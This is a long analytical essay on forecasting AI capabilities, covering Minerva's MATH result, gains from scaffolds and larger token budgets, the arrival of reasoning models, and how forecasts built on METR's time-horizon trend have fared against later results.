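In 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of about 12,000 problems like those in school mathematics contests. The best published score was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022, and did not expect a score above 50 percent until 2025. Google published a score of 50.3 percent on 30 June 2022. Steinhardt (2023) writes in *AI forecasting two years in* that this result was far out in the tail of the forecasters' predictions, and that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

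Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, built Google's Minerva from PaLM, a general language model that Google had already trained. The largest PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8 percent on the MATH benchmark. They trained it further on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics, preserving the formulas that ordinary data cleaning destroys, and put four worked problems in the prompt so that the model would write out its steps. It then scored 33.6 percent. When they had it solve each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 50.3 percent. Voting helps because wrong solutions tend to reach many different answers, while correct ones agree.

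A bigger model alone would have produced a much smaller gain. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored only 4.4 points higher than the 62-billion-parameter version. The smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1 percent, beating a plain PaLM about 67 times its size. Davidson and colleagues later put the compute-equivalent gain of the further training at more than 67 on mathematics tests, and that of the training and voting together at more than 2,000. They estimated that the further training took about 10 percent as much compute as pretraining. For the largest model the figure was nearer 3 percent, because Minerva trained on 26 billion tokens beyond PaLM's 780 billion.

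The gain depended heavily on the test. On GSM8k, a set of simpler word problems, the same further training raised the largest model's score only from 56.5 to 58.8 percent.

Minerva was a capability surprise in the full sense, but part of the surprise came from how little existing models had been tested. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already available to the public, and it scored 19.1 percent. That beat the forecast for mid-2022, though the published record was still 6.9 percent. The timing also mattered, because the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic if Google had published a day later.

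Forecasters did better after seeing Minerva. The best qualifying score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, close to the middle of Steinhardt's forecast. He had listed several possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each might add. Most of these improvements happened, though he had expected only some to. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. This result gives some support to the trend argument's claim that progress has several sources and does not depend on any one of them.

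The contest rules excluded calculators, however, so the 84.3 percent that GPT-4 had reached by August 2023 with a tool for running code did not count. A forecast that was accurate for models working alone was therefore well below what the same generation of models could do with an ordinary tool. By the start of 2025 the best score was 94.8 percent, according to Barnett's (2021) forecasting question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

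### How much a scaffold adds

Google had the weights of PaLM and the computers to keep training it. Most outsiders have neither, so they can usually add only a better prompt or scaffold to a finished model.

METR (2024) compared gains from post-training with gains from scaffolding on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as repairing a server or looking up facts on the web. In a basic scaffold, the raw pretrained GPT-4 completed 5 percent of the tasks, and the June 2023 release, which OpenAI had post-trained, completed 30 percent. METR then added tools for browsing and editing files to the scaffold, had the model propose eight actions at each step, and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best. The score rose to 38 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant.

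Both figures need some adjustment. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so OpenAI's contribution was probably smaller than it looks. METR also lacked full access to GPT-4's weights, and someone who had stolen them might have added more. Still, considerable outside effort improved the model much less than the developer's own post-training did, and two popular open-source agents did worse than METR's basic agent with the same model.

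Newer comparisons also show modest effects. When METR moved its tests from one software system, Vivaria, to another, Inspect, it ran five models on the original tasks in both. The horizon of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in Inspect, going from 122 minutes to 164. GPT-4o had the largest relative difference, with 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6 in Inspect. If horizons double every 131 days, these differences equal one to three months of progress. On METR's newer task suite, the differences for o3 and GPT-4o almost disappeared.

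Programmers often suspect that METR's plain scaffolds get less out of a model than commercial coding agents do. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares its scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5. It recalculates the time horizons on many random redraws of the data. Claude Code produced a longer time horizon than METR's simple scaffold in 50.7 percent of the redraws, and Codex produced a longer one than METR's scaffold in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was significant, and earlier trials with other models had shown no major improvement either.

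One likely reason is that these products are designed for use with a person checking the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present. The researcher thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might improve the results moderately.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, considers the scaffold as important as the model's own ability to scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in Python projects that a model must repair. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's finding that changing the scaffold alone can move scores by up to 11 percent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores rose significantly when the group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together in February 2026.

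These findings are compatible with METR's. A poor scaffold can greatly reduce a model's performance, for instance by cutting it off too early or giving it clumsy tools for editing files. Once the scaffold is adequate, refining it further seems to add little.

### Larger token budgets

The simplest addition is to let an agent work longer. Testers usually stop a run after a certain number of tokens, partly to save money. Until late 2025 this limit rarely affected the result, because agents lost track of the task or failed to recover from a mistake, and more tokens didn't help.

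That had changed by March 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with the security company Irregular. In the study, recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

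AISI later converted the effect into 80 percent time horizons. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lifts the best models' horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14, or 2.8 doublings. AISI had previously estimated, with the smaller budget, that cyber horizons double every 4.7 months. At that pace, the gain from the larger budget matched about thirteen months of progress, without any new model or technique.

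The budget also changes the slope of the trend. Agents need thousands of tokens for tasks that take people a minute, millions for tasks that take an hour and billions for tasks that take a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and it lowers the measured performance of the newest models the most because they could have finished more of those tasks. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. The trend argument's second premise can hold at either budget, since both sets of measurements may lie near a steady curve, but the two curves give different dates for the same threshold.

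Larger token budgets help less, or less consistently, outside cybersecurity. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks in other fields. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, ten times the usual budget added 11.7 percentage points on average, though the sample had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, the gain was 11.9 points. On HealthBench, a medical test, about 600 times the usual budget added 0.3 points.

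The gain was also 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, but there the usual budget was already as high as 16 million tokens. Similarly, in METR's trial of Claude Code, raising Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed its horizon. Testers already seem to allow enough tokens on existing software tasks to see most of what a model can do. On AISI's short cyber tasks, however, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

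AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying out an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues found some evidence for this on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they were not. An attacker trying to break into a computer usually gets that kind of feedback immediately.

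### A forecast that allowed for elicitation

Most forecasts of AI progress don't account separately for elicitation. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made one forecast for models with weak elicitation and another for models with the best available elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified in their simple scaffold and 62.2 percent in the best public scaffold that used it.

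They forecast in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the ratings of leading models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one:

rating = *c* × release date + *d*

They then fitted an S-shaped curve σ, which runs from 0 to 1, to turn ratings into benchmark scores:

score = σ(*e* × rating + *f*)

For weak elicitation, the researchers fitted the curve to 17 models in their own scaffold. For strong elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards. In tests on past data, the method's typical error for leading models was about 9.5 percentage points. The method predicted that by January 2026 agents would solve 54 percent of SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 87 percent with strong. It also predicted that the score with strong elicitation would pass 90 percent around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from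 October 2025 to September 2027.

The forecast for the best agents was good. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, scored 80.8 percent, six points below the forecast, and its predecessor, already available in January, had done about as well. In April, Anthropic reported 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, so the record passed 90 percent within about a month of the expected date.

The forecast for weak elicitation was too low. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 Mini, a small and cheap model from 2025, scored 59.9 percent in a scaffold with little more than a command line. The leading models of January 2026 would presumably have scored higher. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might exceed their estimates. They expected a gap of 33 points between weak and strong elicitation, but the actual gap was at most about 21. Developers had probably trained models to do much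 of what the elaborate scaffolds of 2024 had done for them.

Meanwhile, the benchmark had become a worse measure of ability. OpenAI reports evidence in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, and says that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work. Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores well, but some of the later gains may have come from memorization.

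Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, had a much smaller gap, between 55 percent with weak elicitation and 66 percent with strong. They thought this was probably because far fewer people had tried to get high scores on Cybench. The apparent benefit of elicitation depends on how hard people have looked for it, and for many dangerous abilities, few people publish their attempts.

### Improvements between releases

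Defenders of the trend argument can say that a curve through the best results already includes the gains from elicitation. METR adjusts each agent's setup before measuring it, and the top score on a leaderboard comes from whichever scaffold did best. If people go on improving scaffolds at the usual rate, the slope already reflects those gains. Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best scores well on this basis, without predicting any particular technique. Developers also build successful additions into their next models, so an outsider's improvement may bring an ability forward by only a few months.

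Those few months may matter a great deal if the model is already in public use. METR plots each model at its release date. Suppose a company tests a model in January, finds it safely below a hazard threshold and releases it, and somebody doubles its time horizon with a new scaffold in June. Forecasters using the curve may have expected some model to reach the new level by June. But the company and its regulator decided about this model in January, and nothing prompts them to test it again. If the person with the new scaffold keeps it private, the higher score never appears on a leaderboard. Falling prices can have a similar effect, because a run that only a wealthy attacker could afford in January may be cheap by the end of the year.

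Testers can anticipate some of these gains. A tester with enough money can find out before release whether more tokens would make a model dangerous, and can extrapolate somewhat beyond the largest budget tried. AISI still lists as an open question whether testers can use cheap runs to predict the results of expensive ones. A new method like Minerva's is harder to anticipate, although few outsiders could have carried out that one because it required training a 540-billion-parameter model.

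Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin at a level of ability below the one considered hazardous. The evidence gives some idea of how large the buffer would need to be. A buffer of one doubling in time horizon would have covered every difference METR found between Vivaria and Inspect. It would not have covered the gain in AISI's cyber tests, where the larger token budget alone added almost three doublings.

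## The arrival of reasoning models in 2024

Scaffolds and larger token budgets are publicly known ways to improve models, and anyone can try them. Reasoning models came from work that OpenAI had done in private, and defenders of the surprise argument use them as their main example of an unforeseen change of method. The new models made enormous jumps on a few tests and a modest jump on broader measures, where progress was faster afterwards.

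### Training on checkable answers

The checkable problems that developers use to train reasoning models come mostly from mathematics and coding. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out its reasoning before it answers. An attempt gets a reward *r* of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then compares each reward with the average for that problem:

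advantage = *r* − mean(*r*)

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the model more likely to write text like the correct attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. Nobody shows it how to reason, but if attempts that include a second check or a fresh start succeed more often, training strengthens those habits, and the reasoning usually gets longer. *o1 a technical primer* describes o1 as learning to search for solutions within its own written reasoning, without a separate search program.

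If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, so some of what looks like a new ability may have already been there at a low success rate. To study this, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on 48,000 mathematics problems. On a set of 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training. Yet 12.7 percent of its answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may have used some of those strategies too rarely for them to appear in a sample of 16.

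They also counted how many problems each model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task, the original Qwen model succeeded in 3.8 percent of single attempts but solved 34 percent of the problems at least once. After training on mathematics alone, those figures rose to 9.9 and 51 percent. A tester who ran the original model many times could have found a good part of the later ability before the training, though not all of it. In mathematics, the trained models were usually right more often on the first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts.

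OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* charts o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, against the computation used for reinforcement learning and, separately, for answering. Accuracy rises steadily in both charts, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic. As Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out, steady gains on such a chart require exponentially more computation. Using about a hundred times more computation to answer raises o1's accuracy from roughly 20 percent to 80. The slope for training is half as steep, so the same improvement would take about ten thousand times more reinforcement learning.

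Developers could afford the first few increases in reinforcement learning because they started with so little. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, which was 3.75 percent of its pretraining computation. OpenAI increased its own reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Starting from DeepSeek's level, a developer can multiply this training by about 27 before it uses as much computation as pretraining. After that, the total training budget limits further increases, which is why some observers expected the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 to be temporary.

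### Two large jumps

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced that an unreleased version of o3 had scored 75.7 percent within a $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that running the cheaper version on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 each. If cost rose in proportion to computation, the expensive version would have cost about $2,900 a puzzle.

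François Chollet, who designed the puzzles, was surprised. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3", he wrote, in a passage Willison quotes. But comparing 5 percent with 75.7 percent makes the change look more sudden than it was. OpenAI had trained this o3 on the public practice puzzles. The full o1 had already reached about 30 percent, and in June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had scored more than 40 percent with GPT-4o by having it write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* describes the December tests as using close to the maximum computation. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored 41 percent on its low setting and 53 percent on its medium setting.

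The jump on FrontierMath, a collection of original problems written by mathematicians, needs similar qualifications. When the benchmark appeared in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2 percent of it. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist who had looked at some of the hardest problems, expected that AI would not solve them for at least several years. Six weeks later, OpenAI reported a score of about 25 percent for o3. But about a quarter of the problems were much easier than the ones Tao had seen, and OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark, had access to most of the problems and solutions. The released version of o3 scored about 10 percent in an independent test.

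ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated. GPT-5.2 Pro scored above 90 percent in December 2025, at less than $12 a puzzle. That same month, GPT-5.2 solved about 40 percent of FrontierMath's main set, and later models have scored higher.

Even with all the qualifications, o3 was a capability surprise on both tests. The qualifications still matter because the highest scores came from an expensive preview that the public could not use. A regulator would have had about four months between the announcement and the release, and the released model scored lower on both tests.

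### The same models on broader measures

Scores on a single benchmark can jump because its problems suit a new method. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces that risk by combining many benchmarks into one score. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses no information about release dates or computation, so any trend in the scores comes from the test results. The scale assigns 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The table lists Epoch AI's ECI scores beside METR's time horizons on its original task suite, which are collected in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

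| Model | Released | Reasoning model | ECI | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | No | 127.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130.0 | 18.7 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 135.8 | 22.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised | October 2024 | No | 134.3 | 29.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 | 39.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 141.8 | 56.1 |
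| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 147.1 | 91.3 |

The time-horizon curve has no jump like the one on ARC-AGI-1. The largest step of 2024 came in June, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, more than doubled the previous best. o1-preview added less than four minutes, and the revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook it within six weeks. A forecast that starts from the June model and doubles every seven months gives a horizon of 34 minutes for mid-December, when o1 reached 39. It gives 50 minutes for April 2025, when o3 reached 91 and was about six months ahead of the forecast.

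The ECI shows a clearer break. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the leading models without reasoning training and another to the leading reasoning models. The first rises 6 points a year and the second 14. In September 2024 the second line was already 4.7 points above the first, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

Epoch AI's calculations also allow a rough test of how surprising each model was. The trend line for ordinary models has a 90 percent prediction interval, which should contain the next leading model's score nine times in ten. o1-preview, released in September, fell inside it. The full o1, released in December, scored 142.7, above the interval for that date of 129.0 to 139.2. A forecaster using this line could therefore have attributed o1-preview's score to ordinary variation, but not o1's. A real forecaster would have had less information, because Epoch AI fitted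 the line afterwards and included ordinary models released as late as February 2025.

### Dating the change in slope

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line with a single bend to the best ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 percent interval for the speedup runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for how much. The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview, and the interval for that date ends in August, also before the release. METR's time horizons gave a later date, October 2024, and a smaller speedup of 40 percent.

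The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* questions the usual explanation that reasoning models made the trend steeper. If the trend steepened in February or March 2024, reasoning models can't have been the cause, because they didn't arrive until September. Several models without built-in reasoning also lie on the steeper part.

Some of the mismatch comes from the way the line is fitted. Its two segments have to meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump and can only bend earlier to reach the higher level. Epoch AI's separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models cross in early February 2024, so a joined line would tend to bend months too early even if nothing had changed until September.

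That probably doesn't explain everything. Among ordinary models, the best score rose by 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points in the next eleven months, to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, but ordinary models also seem to have improved faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) acknowledges that "reasoning" is a label for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation while answering. Some of these changes may have improved models that Epoch AI counts as ordinary.

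In that report, Epoch AI also tested the break more rigorously by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each dataset and checking how well they predicted later models' results. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from two separate lines, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

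The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Developers have not focused on these conditions in reinforcement learning. WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. Still, the three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so they are weak evidence about skills that nobody can grade automatically. The slopes may also shift a little, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the ECI moved to a new statistical model in November 2026.

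Industry-wide curves also hide differences between companies. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately and concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, a year apart. Epoch AI's scores show a clear break around 2024 for OpenAI but hardly any for Anthropic. OpenAI gained 2.6 points in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and 18.3 in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3. Anthropic gained 14.8 points in the fifteen months from Claude 2 to the revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before it had released a reasoning model, and 15.7 in the next thirteen months.

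A June 2026 study found that models' time horizons double only about once a year when the models can't write out their reasoning. METR estimates that for models released since 2023, time horizons double every 131 days, or 2.8 times a year. If the two figures are comparable, a rough estimate is that nearly two thirds of the doublings depend on written reasoning. This share overstates the contribution of reinforcement learning alone, because agents also wrote out their steps before 2024, and models trained to reason in writing are at a disadvantage when they can't. Even so, the estimate makes it hard to argue that the trend would have continued at the same pace whatever methods developers had used.

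### A tenfold gain in computation

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the unit that Davidson and colleagues used for scaffolds and fine-tuning. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining computation of OpenAI's models to their scores, then used it to estimate how much computation GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. To match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value around 10, although the reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more training computation than the models they were based on.

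A comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, suggests that training and longer answers contributed about equally. A tenfold gain would then combine a roughly threefold gain from each. The estimates are loose because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, and it left out other improvements made in the same period.

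The gain was broad but uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did hardly any better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Epoch AI thought that tasks with easily checked answers benefited most, but still found it hard to predict how much scores on a given test would improve. Someone who had known everything about the new method in 2024 would therefore have had trouble predicting which dangerous skills it would improve.

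Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading companies regularly find improvements equivalent to about 1.2 times the computation, sometimes 2 times, and every once in a while 10 times. Reasoning training is one of the rare large improvements. The many small ones will average out into a steady trend, but a tenfold improvement can make a forecast wrong by a year or more, and Amodei's description doesn't indicate when to expect the next one.

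### Curves that predict reinforcement learning

The skeptics' best evidence is that reinforcement learning itself became predictable soon after it became important. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with training. They describe it with this curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*(*C*) is the share of test problems the model solves after training with computation *C*, and *R*₀ is the share it solved at the start. *A* is the ceiling that performance approaches with unlimited training. *C*ₘ is the computation at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. When *B* is 2, close to the value for their best method, the model has made 80 percent of the possible gain at twice *C*ₘ and 94 percent at four times *C*ₘ. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is a flattened S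 whose middle looks much like the straight lines in OpenAI's charts.

Their largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and predicted the results up to 45,000. This is impressive because many engineers had considered this kind of training erratic, and it would let a company decide early whether a run is worth continuing. But the forecasts extend each run by a factor of two or three, far less than the tenfold increase between o1 and o3. They also cover held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so they predict how much a model will improve on the kind of problem it is trained on.

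Cheng and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting other skills. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs and extended them to 350 steps, nearly doubling the computation. The predictions held up well in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning. A curve that levels off and a line that keeps rising fitted the early data almost equally well. Later, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the rising line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

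Each curve describes one recipe, a particular combination of training algorithm, data and settings. Khatri and colleagues found that recipes have different ceilings, and that one that looks better in a short run can end up worse in a long one. In one experiment, changing only the numerical precision of the calculations in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A curve fitted before the change would have correctly predicted the old recipe's performance but not the new ceiling. Going from ordinary post-training to reasoning models was a far larger change.

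Such curves therefore help people who already have the training method. Once OpenAI had its first convincing results in mid-2023, its researchers could in principle have plotted them and estimated what a larger run would do. Outsiders had no data to plot until September 2024. For that period, the evidence supports requiring companies to report new training methods and their early results to regulators more than it supports relying on public trends.

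### How often technologies jump

Breaks in other technologies help show how unusual this one was. In 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a search for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. They included the first nuclear weapons, which greatly increased explosive power per kilogram, and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. AI Impacts had picked many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump in them, so the rate for an ordinary technology is probably lower.

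The size of the 2024 break, expressed as time ahead of the earlier trend, depends almost entirely on the measure. ARC-AGI-1 scores had risen by 5 points in four years, so o3's gain of about 70 points equalled more than fifty years of progress at that rate. On the ECI, o1 was about sixteen months ahead of the trend for ordinary models, and on METR's time horizons, o3 was about six months ahead. A regulator who followed only these two broad measures would have been months late, but one worried about a particular skill could have been as badly wrong as the people who followed ARC-AGI-1.

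## Forecasts made from the trend and how they turned out

If the trend argument is right, people who extended METR's curve should have made good forecasts. Enough of them wrote down numbers and dates in 2025 and 2026 to check this. Results fell below the forecasts of those who expected a sudden leap in early 2025 and above the forecasts of those who relied on the seven-month doubling time.

### From a doubling time to a date

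If the best time horizon is *h* today and doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it is

*h* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Setting this equal to a target *H* and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the wait:

*t* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and a working month is about 160 hours. The ratio is 32, or five doublings. The doubling times that METR published in January 2026 put the working month almost a year and a half apart, counting from the release of Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025:

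| Doubling time | Models used | Wait for five doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 443 days | February 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 655 days | September 2027 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 980 days | July 2028 |

(The 443 days come from METR's unrounded figure of 88.6.)

If a forecast gets the trend's slope (its doubling time) wrong, the error in the predicted date grows with the distance to the target. Someone who assumes a doubling time of 196 days when the true figure is 131 will predict one doubling 65 days too late and five doublings 325 days too late.

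Misjudging the target level by a given factor shifts the forecast date by the same number of days, however far away the target is. If the level that matters turns out to be 40 hours or 640 hours instead of 160, the date moves two doublings earlier or later, which is 262 days at the middle rate. Mismeasuring the present horizon by the same factor has the same effect.

A timing error means giving the starting point the wrong date. For example, a forecaster might count from a model's release when the company had already been using something just as capable for two months. Every date in the forecast would then be two months too late.

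### Forecasts made in 2025

At the start of 2025, AI companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, saw reasonably good arguments that progress would be very fast, and he thought the time horizon might reach eight hours by August. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, METR measured its time horizon at 137 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of his figure.

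Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. The data seemed consistent with a single step up when o3 appeared, followed by a pace closer to the old one. He forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, which would bring the horizon to two working weeks around the start of 2028. He also lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 percent to about 15 percent.

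The revised forecast turned out to be too slow. If the horizon is 80 hours at the start of 2028 and doubles every 170 days, it passes 40 hours in July 2027. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reportedly has a horizon of about a working week, so models reached that level some ten months early. Part of the miss was an error of level. METR's new task suite later raised GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, and that difference is worth 108 days at Greenblatt's rate. The other six months or so came from the slope. (The 40 hours is a round number from METR's newest suite, TH2, so this score and the ones below that use it are approximate.)

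*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the one before. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress on the 80 percent time horizon in 2025 went at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario. But the graph the group originally shared had an error that made the curve steeper, and progress went at only 0.66 times the pace that graph showed. Across everything the group tracked, including company valuations and computing power, progress went at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace.

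The same trajectory puts the 80 percent horizon at about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026, which looks much harder to achieve. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching 120 hours by December would require a doubling about every seven weeks.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, lengthened its timelines during 2025 and shortened them again in early 2026, partly because it had switched to METR's new suite and added newly measured models. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group uses that term for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

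Extending METR's trend line gave better forecasts for 2025 than arguing for a leap, though it slightly underestimated the pace of progress. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached the task lengths implied by the seven-month doubling trend one to three months early.

The original METR paper, published in March 2025, also gave a shorter doubling time of 118 days for models released since 2024. The leading model then was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of 56 minutes. Extending that figure at the seven-month rate gives 96 minutes by GPT-5's release and 137 by Claude Opus 4.5's. The 118-day rate gives 147 and 279, both within 10 percent of the 138 and 289 minutes METR measured on the same suite.

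Few people trusted that line, since it rested on six models, and for a while their caution looked justified. In autumn 2025 METR measured Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at just under two hours, shorter than GPT-5's. A participant in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* wrote that the "faster exponential" some people had expected "did not hold up", but acknowledged that this was a single data point. Another participant objected that the comparison mixed Anthropic's models with OpenAI's. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 about eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, and its horizon was more than twice as long.

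### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra overestimated 2025 scores on nearly every benchmark she forecast. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she predicted that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was around 40.

Cotra started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which turns 5 hours into 20, and added a few hours in case the recent speedup was real. In March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she worked out what stricter extrapolation would have given for the end of 2026. Doubling every seven months gives 16 hours, doubling every 118 days gives 43, and doubling every three and a half months, the pace of 2025 alone, gives 54. She thought she would probably have done better to extend the trend from the previous year than the trend from the previous seven years.

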